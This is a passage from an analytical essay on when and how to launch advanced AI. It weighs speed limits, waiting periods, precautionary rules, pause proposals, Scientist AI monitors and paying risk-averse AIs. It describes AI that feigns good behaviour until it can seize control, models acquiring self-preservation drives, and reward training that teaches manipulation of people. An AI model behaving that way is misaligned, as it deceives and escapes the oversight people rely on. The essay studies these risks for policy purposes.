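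The November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models in general. The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei points out that companies have long used AI for routine jobs such as making chips run more efficiently or writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which no model can do yet. The law needs to draw a line somewhere between the two.

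Amodei proposes requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. As worded, the policy lets safety researchers use the model from the first day, which gives them a short head start. Anthropic can also continue its capabilities research with older models during the wait.

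The company has also postponed pretraining its next model, from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

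During the delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also held back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The fixes show that people used the time, but we can infer little about launch risk from their number alone, because some of the issues may have been trivial and a company with perfectly secure computers can still train a model with the wrong aims.

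A six-week delay would pass the test in the worked example. About 0.09 percent of humanity dies in six weeks, while six weeks of research would cut a 2 percent risk by about 0.15 percentage points if research halves the risk each year. This assumes that six weeks before pretraining are as useful as six weeks with the finished system, which Bostrom would dispute.

### Learning by waiting

Economists who study dangerous technologies distinguish two ways of finding out whether one is safe. In learning by waiting, knowledge improves over time even if nobody uses the technology more. In learning by doing, people find out by using it more widely or making it more powerful.

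Acemoglu and Lensman study learning by waiting. In their model, every sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some cannot switch back to the old one.

Let μ be the probability that a disaster will come, given that none has come yet, and let λ be the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if there is going to be one. As time passes without a disaster, μ changes at the rate

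dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In the paper's numerical example, the probability that the new technology is dangerous (μ) starts at 20 percent. If it is dangerous, the yearly rate of disaster (λ) is 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 to about 3 percent. A planner should therefore let the sectors with the least potential damage adopt the technology first and add the others as confidence in its safety grows. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

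Now suppose the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year. Adoption should then be slower, taking almost 60 years to complete, even though the technology is better. A disaster would do more damage as the technology becomes more capable. A short delay would also lose only a small part of the technology's value, because so much of that value lies in the distant future.

This is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's result that a better life after AGI favors an earlier launch. The results differ mostly because Acemoglu and Lensman's planner looks after a household that lives forever, so nobody dies while waiting. If we add today's death rate of 0.76 percent to the household's discount rate of 4 percent a year, their formula gives full adoption after about 37 years for the slower-improving technology and 35 for the faster one. With these numbers, and for people now alive, faster improvement no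 longer delays full adoption.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are a poor guide for an AGI developer. In the example, half of the affected sectors can go back to the old technology, but human extinction would leave no sectors. The model is more useful for explaining why private companies tend to go too fast. A company that bears only part of the damage from a disaster will adopt the technology sooner than society would want. It may also start with the uses that are most harmful to everyone else, because those can be the least harmful to the company.

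### Learning by doing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns just as much while it waits, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and shows that the assumption matters a great deal. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted, so it ranges from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

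The table shows how much AI society should adopt in the first period. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and also damage of 4 if AI turns out to be harmful. The second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. In the last column, a laboratory has an even chance of detecting harmful AI during the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by doing, AI can be withdrawn | Learning by doing, AI is permanent | Lab learning, AI is permanent |
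|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | All | All | 69 percent | None |
| 26 percent | None | All | 47 percent | None |
| 30 percent | None | All | None | None |

If society can withdraw the AI later, it should adopt it fully even at a 30 percent chance of harm. Society expects a small loss in the first period, but it learns whether the AI is safe and can keep it only if it is. If adoption is permanent, the effect of being able to learn depends on what society would have done otherwise. At a 20 percent chance of harm, it would have adopted the AI fully, and the chance to learn makes it hold some back. At 26 percent, it would have adopted none, and the chance to learn makes some adoption worthwhile. If society can learn the same thing in a laboratory, it has no reason to adopt early an AI that it can't withdraw.

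Gans has job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks in mind. These harms depend on how millions of people respond, so using AI has a real advantage over studying it in a laboratory. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends experiments small enough that people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a similar compromise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A regulator decides whether a developer may release a system immediately or must first test it in a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator decides whether the developer may release the system or must withdraw it.

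A developer of AGI needs to learn both by building models and by studying the ones it has. Amodei's remark about bacteria is about learning by building, since researchers had to build stronger models before they had anything worth studying. The case for slowing down now is that researchers have barely begun to study the models they already have, so they can keep learning while they wait to build stronger ones.

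Building more slowly also has an advantage that is often hard to see in economists' models of adoption. A developer can advance capabilities more slowly while the public keeps using existing models as widely as before. The developer still learns from that use, and misses only what it would have learned from stronger models.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that may learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. In each period the company chooses how far to scale it up, and it can never scale it back down. The company learns at least as much as the regulator, but its interests differ from society's because it may suffer less if the technology is bad, or receive an outsized share of the gains if it is good.

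The regulator does not know what the company has learned, how it learns, or exactly how far its interests differ. It could use taxes, fixed caps, changing caps, or some mixture. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule whose worst case is best for society, where the worst case is the least favorable combination of company interests and ways of learning.

The best rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it made the decision itself, using only the information it has. It forbids the company to go faster and charges nothing for going slower. When new evidence arrives, the regulator recalculates the best path and adjusts the limit.

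The first half of the proof shows that no rule can guarantee society a better outcome than it would get if the regulator ran the technology itself, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The second, harder half shows that the speed limit guarantees at least that outcome, because a company that chooses to go slower than the limit makes society better off.

Suppose one more step of scaling is worth 10 to both society and the company if the technology is good. If it is bad, society loses 100 and the company loses only 20. The company will take the step unless it thinks the chance of a bad technology is above one third. Society is better off stopping if that chance is above about 9 percent. So if even the company wants to stop, stopping is also better for society, and the regulator should allow it.

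The company may still take a step that society would reject if it knew what the company knows. For example, the company will go ahead if it privately thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is bad. The regulator can't prevent this without the company's information. But the regulator's estimate already accounts for such cases, so on average society does no worse than if the regulator had made the decision.

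In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo found that a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota gives the best guarantee in a model that includes only learning by doing. Their newer paper also shows that, assuming a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and that a regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a company that expected the rules to change could speed up or slow down to influence the new ones.

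The main model is about learning, but its results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make a bad technology good, as safety research might. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a more powerful technology is harder to fix, which gives the regulator another reason to go slowly.

The theorem supports limiting speed but does not specify the limit. The best path depends on the regulator's estimate of the danger. If that estimate is high enough, the best speed is zero, so supporters of a complete halt could accept the theorem. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it. Their model has only one company, so it does not cover what happens when a rival ignores the limit. It also requires the regulator to measure how far the company has scaled, which may be difficult when progress comes from better algorithms inside a private laboratory.

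Amodei's waiting period only partly resembles this rule. It would be adaptive if an agency could lengthen the wait after bad news. But it restricts when a new model may help with research, not how much more capable the next model can be. A company could therefore make a very large advance with its older models and still comply fully.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Many people suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because it suits them. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026), an article from The Conversation, lists several ways they could benefit. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A voluntary slowdown could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The companies could also spend the time making money from their existing models,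 and a pause would be a convenient excuse if progress were stalling anyway.

Others doubt that the companies mean it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite. When Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei seemed to want to continue at full speed.

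Some of these suspicions fit the facts better than others. Progress does not seem to be stalling, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei's proposed law also does not look like an attempt to avoid regulation, because it would leave states free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that complied could still be liable for harm they caused. The waiting period would mostly affect the leaders, since it would apply to companies that train significantly more capable models. The concern about smaller rivals is more serious, because large companies can more easily afford audits and embedded evaluators.

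A policy can be right even if it benefits its supporters. If slower progress reduces the chance of a catastrophe, people outside the industry gain far more from it than the companies do. Suspicion of the companies' motives is a good reason for outsiders to check whether a company has slowed down, and Amodei makes the same argument for embedded evaluators.

### Whether the steps are too small

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait extremely short. If it takes six more generations of models before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control, six waits would add up to 84 days. Even this overstates the delay, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

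During a waiting period, Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026) account for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by about a month and 60-day waits by about four months. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so the main measure falls well short of the goal even with 60-day waits.

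Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a small first step and says it may get longer. Even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately working on its successor, and it makes Anthropic set up the procedures that a longer wait would need. These are reasonable arguments for trying the wait as an experiment, but they do not show that it makes anyone much safer.

Anthropic will not adopt the 60 to 90 days without some assurance that its competitors will do the same. Häggström considers this indefensible, because someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do. The principle is hard to reject if stopping would delay the catastrophe. Amodei's position requires that, if Anthropic stopped, a rival would build something at least as dangerous almost as soon.

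### Driving in fog

Häggström also has an objection that would apply even to much larger steps. He imagines driving at 90 kilometers an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see. Amodei's first essay seemed to propose slowing to 50, but after the second, Häggström thinks 85 would be more accurate. The car goes over the edge at any of these speeds, so the driver should stop.

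Slowing down helps a driver who can see some distance ahead. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 90. For AGI, the disagreement is about how far ahead a developer can see danger. The Hugging Face attack suggests that developers can see a little way ahead. The agents' behavior was alarming, but the damage was small and companies had a chance to respond. If dangerous abilities arrive gradually, more such warnings should come before anything irreversible happens.

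Warning signs may not arrive gradually. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster is evidence of safety because a disaster could have happened at any time. But if the danger begins only above some level of capability, we learn almost nothing about it from safe years below that level. A system with the wrong aims might also behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, in which case the first clear warning would be the catastrophe itself. With smaller steps, the first dangerous model would still be only slightly past the threshold. That is reassuring if a slightly dangerous model would cause a containable accident, but not if it could already take control.

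Time also helps if researchers use it to see further ahead, for example by learning to read a model's aims from its internal workings. Häggström's driver could park and wait for the fog to lift. Amodei's argument about 2023 implies that parking too early would have left the driver in the fog, because researchers needed stronger models to learn much. The main question between them is whether that is still true. If researchers can learn most of what they need from existing models, the developer loses little knowledge by stopping, and the remaining reasons to continue are the benefits of AI and the fear of rivals.

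## The case for not launching until safety is shown

Häggström wants the developer to stop because he thinks it is heading for catastrophe. Some people would oppose launching even if the chance of catastrophe were only 2 percent. They might say that a catastrophe would destroy every future generation, that anyone taking an irreversible step should first have to show it is safe, or that nobody asked the people who would bear the risk. One can accept any of these arguments without the others, and they have different implications for when to launch.

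### Future generations

On the impersonal view, extinction is far worse than the deaths of 8.2 billion people, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many there could be in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

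Bostrom concluded that these figures favor safety over speed, even though they look like a reason to hurry. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1 percent of that time, which is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing all of it. Because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

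By this reasoning, the developer of the 2 percent system should wait a long time, but not forever. A year of delay loses about a billionth of the future, while the first year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point. If research keeps halving the risk each year, waiting remains worthwhile for about 24 years, until the risk is around 1 in 700 million.

The argument depends on counting people who may never exist. In the same paper, Bostrom also considered counting only people who exist or will exist anyway. If none of us will live to see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person alive, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. If some of us might live that long, speed matters too, because we have to survive until the technology arrives. Bostrom's 2026 models develop this second case.

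Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls ignoring future people here "a morally glaring omission". Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic but writes the essay in a personal capacity. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity would be considerably worse than the deaths of everyone now alive can agree with him, without accepting that ten trillion lives are lost every second.

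### Extinction from other causes

The 24-year wait leaves out the chance that humanity dies out from something else in the meantime, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. A safe AGI might protect us from these threats. Let λ be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and let P(t) be the chance that a system launched after t years is safe. If a safe launch secures humanity's future for good and an unsafe one ends it, the chance of a good outcome is

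W(t) = e^(−λt) · P(t).

Suppose a developer wants to maximize the chance that humanity survives until the launch and that the launch is safe. If P(t) is the chance that a launch at time t is safe, and λ is the yearly rate of extinction from other causes, waiting is worthwhile as long as P(t) grows by a larger fraction each year than λ. When research lowers the launch risk at a constant proportional rate r, the best time to launch is when that risk falls to λ/(λ + r).

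If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, and the launch risk starts at 2 percent and halves every year, the developer should launch after about 3.8 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 0.14 percent.

| Years of waiting | Launch risk (percent) | Chance of extinction during the wait (percent) | Total chance of extinction (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
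| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Almost 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Launching a year too early or too late makes little difference. Waiting 20 years for near-perfect safety is almost as bad as launching today.

Views between this calculation and the person-affecting one count both the deaths during the delay and the loss of future generations. If extinction is twice as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the best wait is about a year and a half. If it is ten times as bad, the best wait is three years, and if a hundred times, about three years and eight months. Above a factor of about ten, the background risk determines the best wait, so the developer does not need to know how many people the universe could hold.

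That risk is hard to estimate. Carlsmith gets 0.1 percent a year by rounding up the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6 percent a century for threats other than AI. Other estimates are much lower. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) describes a forecasting study in which nuclear experts gave a median estimate of 0.55 percent for human extinction from nuclear technology by 2100, which is less than 0.01 percent a year. With a total background risk of 0.01 percent a year, the best wait for the 2 percent system would be seven years. If AI short of AGI made biological weapons so easy to build that the background risk rose to 0.5 percent a year, the best wait would be a year and a half.

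### Why the formula always says to launch eventually

If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, then under the formula, the developer should launch at some point unless the system is certain to kill everyone. Without a launch, humanity will almost surely die out eventually, so even a small chance of a safe launch is better than none.

The formula also gives the longest wait that could be worthwhile, whatever we assume about research. Launching a system with a 2 percent risk today gives a 98 percent chance of a good outcome. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of surviving a 20-year wait is also about 98 percent, so waiting longer can't improve the odds, even if the system is then perfectly safe. The limit is about 105 years for a 10 percent launch risk and about 4,600 years for a 99 percent risk.

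Few people would launch a system with a 99 percent risk just because humanity can't last forever. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would survive for another 1,000 years on average without AGI. The formula gives those years no value, because it counts only the chance of reaching a secure future. Anyone who values them should wait longer before launching.

People may also find ways to become safer without AGI. Suppose the background risk starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every 50 years, thanks to better vaccines, arms control or weaker AI. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely without AGI is then about 93 percent. If survival without AGI counts as success, a developer whose system has a 20 percent risk that research can't reduce should never launch it. The argument for launching eventually therefore depends on the assumption that only AGI can make us safe.

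The same formula shows why a self-interested developer or government may launch too early. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1 percent. A government that puts its own yearly chance of being destroyed at 1 percent would launch when the launch risk fell to about 9 percent. If someone published a safety technique that cut the risk from 12 to 8 percent, that government might launch immediately, and everyone else could be worse off than if the technique had stayed secret.

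### The burden of proof

Another argument for holding back does not require an estimate of launch risk. On this view, when harm could be irreversible, the builder should have to show that the system is safe, rather than critics having to show that it is dangerous. This is one form of the precautionary principle.

The slogan is too vague to guide a developer. Among the versions set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* is one by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. It tells us to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad (a rule known as maximin), but only if four conditions hold:

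- we have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes
- we care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes
- the threats are realistic.

A developer of AGI could plausibly meet all of these conditions except the second. The possible gains include cures for most diseases, which matter a great deal to people who are dying now. The cautious option doesn't guarantee safety either, since holding back leaves humanity exposed to war and pandemics. Gardiner's version fits a case in which caution sacrifices little and is sure to work. Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that such cases are too easy to be useful, because almost every decision rule would recommend caution in them.

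Steel's version of the precautionary principle has three parts. First, scientific uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. Second, any use of the principle must specify the harm, the evidence needed and the precaution. Third, the precaution must be proportional, which Steel defines by two tests. The consistency test is that a rule that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. The efficiency test is that, among the precautions that pass the first test, we should prefer the least costly.

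The consistency test is a reply to the best-known objection to the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the principle forbids everything. Launching AGI might cause extinction, but so might failing to launch it, if a pandemic comes that AGI would have stopped. Mandel warns that a civilization too attached to the principle could block the technology it needs to survive. The objection succeeds if the rule is "never do anything that could conceivably lead to extinction".

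Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that sensible versions apply only to serious and credible threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Steel rejects another possible reply, that a precaution's side effects can be left out of the decision. For example, it would be unreasonable to ignore the spread of resistant bacteria when deciding whether to give antibiotics before surgery.

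We can apply Steel's tests to the 2 percent system using the rule "postpone any step with more than a 1 percent chance of causing extinction". The rule forbids launching today but permits a one-year delay, which carries only a 0.1 percent chance of extinction from other causes. After a year the launch risk has fallen to 1 percent, so the developer may launch. Under the efficiency test, the delay should be no longer than that.

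A stricter limit of 0.1 percent fails the consistency test because it forbids both launching and waiting. The launch risk takes about 4.3 years to fall that far, and waiting that long carries a 0.43 percent chance of extinction. The strictest limit that passes is about 0.28 percent, which the launch risk reaches after about 2.8 years. A carefully stated precautionary rule therefore forbids both launching at a 2 percent risk and waiting until the risk is practically zero.

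The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that builders who bear the burden of proof have to show safety only to some agreed standard, not with certainty. This burden also means that a company has to study its system to make the case for safety. If it could launch unless someone proved danger, it would have a reason not to look for danger.

Supporters also appeal to history. With asbestos, for example, people waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent much of the damage. Steel looked at supposed examples of excessive caution and found that many had led to no regulation and others only to mild measures, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This is good evidence that regulators usually act too late, but it is less informative about a halt to AGI, which would impose far greater losses than a warning label and be much harder to reverse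 if governments had built institutions to enforce it.

### Consent

A launch exposes everyone on Earth to the risk and nobody can opt out, whereas Bostrom's heart patient could refuse the operation. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores this difference. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticizes such analysis for adding up costs and benefits regardless of who gets them or whether people took the risk willingly. Simon Caney makes a related point about climate change, where almost all the benefits go to the people who create the risk. His objection also applies, though less strongly, to an AGI developer. Its owners would become very rich if the launch went well, but cures would also help people who own no shares.

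Consent can't mean that every person must agree. Drivers impose a small risk on every pedestrian they pass, and requiring unanimous agreement would end driving. The people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to it either, and future people can't agree to a launch or a delay.

One reply is that killing people is worse than failing to save them, so the developer needs permission to launch but not to hold back. Steel finds this distinction unhelpful for defending regulation, because a government that bans something is also acting and is responsible for the harm its ban does. But the distinction gives more support to a developer that only holds back its own system than to a worldwide ban that stops other people from launching theirs.

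The argument from consent shows that the developer's staff are the wrong people to accept the risk for everyone else. A vote by an elected legislature would be a better basis for a launch, though it would cover only one country. The 1998 Wingspread statement on the precautionary principle, produced by a conference of about 35 scientists, lawyers and others, similarly says that decisions must be open and democratic and must include those who might be affected. The argument doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk, because people who are old or ill may accept risks that the young and healthy would refuse.

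### Nuclear power and aviation

Governments already limit the risks some industries may impose on the public, and they don't allow anything close to 2 percent. If each flight had a 2 percent chance of crashing, an airport with 500 departures a day would average ten crashes a day. If each nuclear reactor had a 2 percent chance of a major accident each year, a country with 50 reactors would average one a year. No regulator would license either industry on those terms, even though a major reactor accident would leave nearly all of humanity alive.

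The comparison is not entirely fair. Flights happen every day, so a small risk on each one adds up, whereas the developer launches the first system only once. An airline can also delay a flight without many people dying. The patient who accepts a 2 percent risk in surgery is not being reckless. But regulators of aircraft and reactors can learn from accidents and tighten their rules, and nobody could do that after human extinction.

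The comparison is more persuasive as an argument about procedure. Carlsmith thinks a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to present a safety case, a detailed argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. The case should be at least as thorough as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also thinks it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear standards. Requirements on AI companies fall far short of this.

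### Who would hold back

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, wants to prevent dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) sets out its plan. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as slowly as it could without losing to China.

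Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, rather than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, likewise spoke in Axios' *First look* (2026) of spreading the development over "maybe a decade or so".

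The table above shows that ten years would be too long for the 2 percent system. But it would be about right for a more dangerous system and slower research. If the launch risk were 20 percent and research removed a quarter of it each year, the same formula would give a wait of about 14 years. The group's plan therefore makes most sense for someone who thinks the developer's estimate of 2 percent is too low.

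In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. They want nobody to build it. Because they think the risk is so high, their position doesn't require giving up a large benefit to avoid a small risk. Even in Bostrom's models, a risk as high as they estimate would make a long wait or no launch at all the best choice.

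Yudkowsky and Soares's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations. A new international agency would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Its executive council could permit exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for example for medical technology. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against merely preparing the means to stop later, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

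The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has published a similar plan. MIRI's *Summary* of it describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome of building superhuman AI with present methods. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also raises the possibility that the chance of extinction is only 10 percent. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, a 10 percent chance could justify a halt of up to about 105 years, so a halt of several decades could still be worthwhile if research were slow. If the chance were 2 percent, a halt of several decades would not be worthwhile unless the background risk were well below 0.1 percent a year.

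Lawfare's reviewer found the book's central claim unproven and thought it depended on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. These are fair reasons to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, but they do not show that the risk is as low as 2 percent.

### How holding back can go wrong

Carlsmith supports slowing AI down and gives one of the more careful accounts of when doing so is worthwhile. If we count the 0.75 percent of people who die each year and a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give future people. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

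For the same reason, Carlsmith criticizes advocates who favor a halt even at a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how quickly research is reducing that risk. Demanding a formal proof of safety, or near-unanimous agreement among experts, can also be a mistake, because the other dangers continue while everyone waits. Carlsmith would rather set a standard for each new level of capability and reconsider it as circumstances change.

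Those calculations assume that everyone stops, but a government can monitor large data centers much more easily than it can monitor ideas. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but a halt that controls only chips would still get weaker every year.

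Someone also has to decide when the pause ends. Within one country, a regulator can study a company's secrets and approve its system without revealing those secrets to competitors. An international body would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted, and each country would expect the other to learn its methods through the staff. If the countries can't solve this problem, they may agree to stop and then have no way to approve a safe system. The pause could then become the permanent ban that Bostrom warns of. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* also gives this outcome a considerable chance.

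Carlsmith worries most that enforcement would concentrate power. Countries might merge their AI projects into one, or a single country might become strong enough to stop all the others. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian states and be dominated by them, a danger Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates too often dismiss. But an unrestrained race could also concentrate power, and a pause would give people time to build checks on it.

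A developer that holds back only its own system avoids most of these dangers, but it can't prevent a rival from launching. Even so, Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could use chip controls to hold off the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and that those would be the most valuable years for safety research. If the 2 percent estimate is right and research keeps halving the risk, the delay required by the impersonal calculation is less than four years.

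## The case for building a less dangerous first system

The developer in the worked example can change what it builds as well as when it launches. Suppose the 2 percent launch risk comes from a 4 percent chance that the system is misaligned and a 50 percent chance that a misaligned system would cause a catastrophe. Safety research mostly tries to lower the first number, but a different design could lower the second. Cutting the second to 5 percent would reduce launch risk to 0.2 percent. Research that halves the risk each year would take more than three years to achieve the same reduction.

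### A system that predicts but does not pursue goals

The leading AI companies mostly want to build agents, which plan and act on their own to achieve a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) instead proposes Scientist AI, which would answer questions. The paper argues that an agent must have intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could do little except state probabilities.

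The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data and weighs them against each other. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. If asked whether a compound will shrink a tumor, it might give a probability of 30 percent and list the assumptions behind that figure. People would then decide whether to test the compound.

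Bengio and colleagues think current training methods can give a model goals that nobody chose. A language model first learns to predict what people write, and it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation along the way. Companies then reward it for answers that people like, which can teach it to influence people instead of informing them.

Scientist AI's training data would separate what somebody said from what is true. If somebody writes on a website that AI will never surpass humans, the system would take as fact only that somebody wrote this, and would treat the claim itself as a hypothesis to be given a probability. Training would also never reward an answer for its effects on the world. A system rewarded whenever its election forecasts came true could increase its reward by swaying voters. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data, and the outcomes of its forecasts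 could be added only to the data for a later round of training.

Such a system could also check other AIs. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and ordinary code blocks the action if the estimate is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch and recommends combining the predictor with independent checks on the whole system.

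Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue mathematically that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To bring about a catastrophe, a predictor would have to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way, or by a very large amount. Few possible predictors would do this, and training gives them no reward for it. The result is

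P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before any training, in any group of predictors with similar scores on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

The result depends on those two numbers, and Bengio and colleagues give general arguments that both should be small. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or any agent that people build around the predictor. For example, an honest predictor will call a dangerous experiment safe if the data contain no sign of the danger. The paper lists requirements for sorting the training data but gives no finished algorithm for doing so.

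The case in both papers is theoretical. LawZero (2026), the Montreal organization developing Scientist AI, announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources. LawZero will use them to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

### An AI that would rather be paid

A developer that wants to build an agent could try to make rebellion unattractive to it. A misaligned AI may have little to lose by rebelling, because its developer would modify it or shut it down if it openly pursued its own aims. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, from the research group Forethought, suggests paying AIs so that they have something to lose.

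Payment works badly if the AI is risk-neutral. If it had an even chance of taking over the universe, it would demand more than half the universe to cooperate, even if it fully trusted the developer to pay. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want developers to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. (This is separate from the developer's own attitude to risk.) They recommend the utility function

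u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. If α is 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $400 has 0.98, and the whole universe has almost exactly 1.

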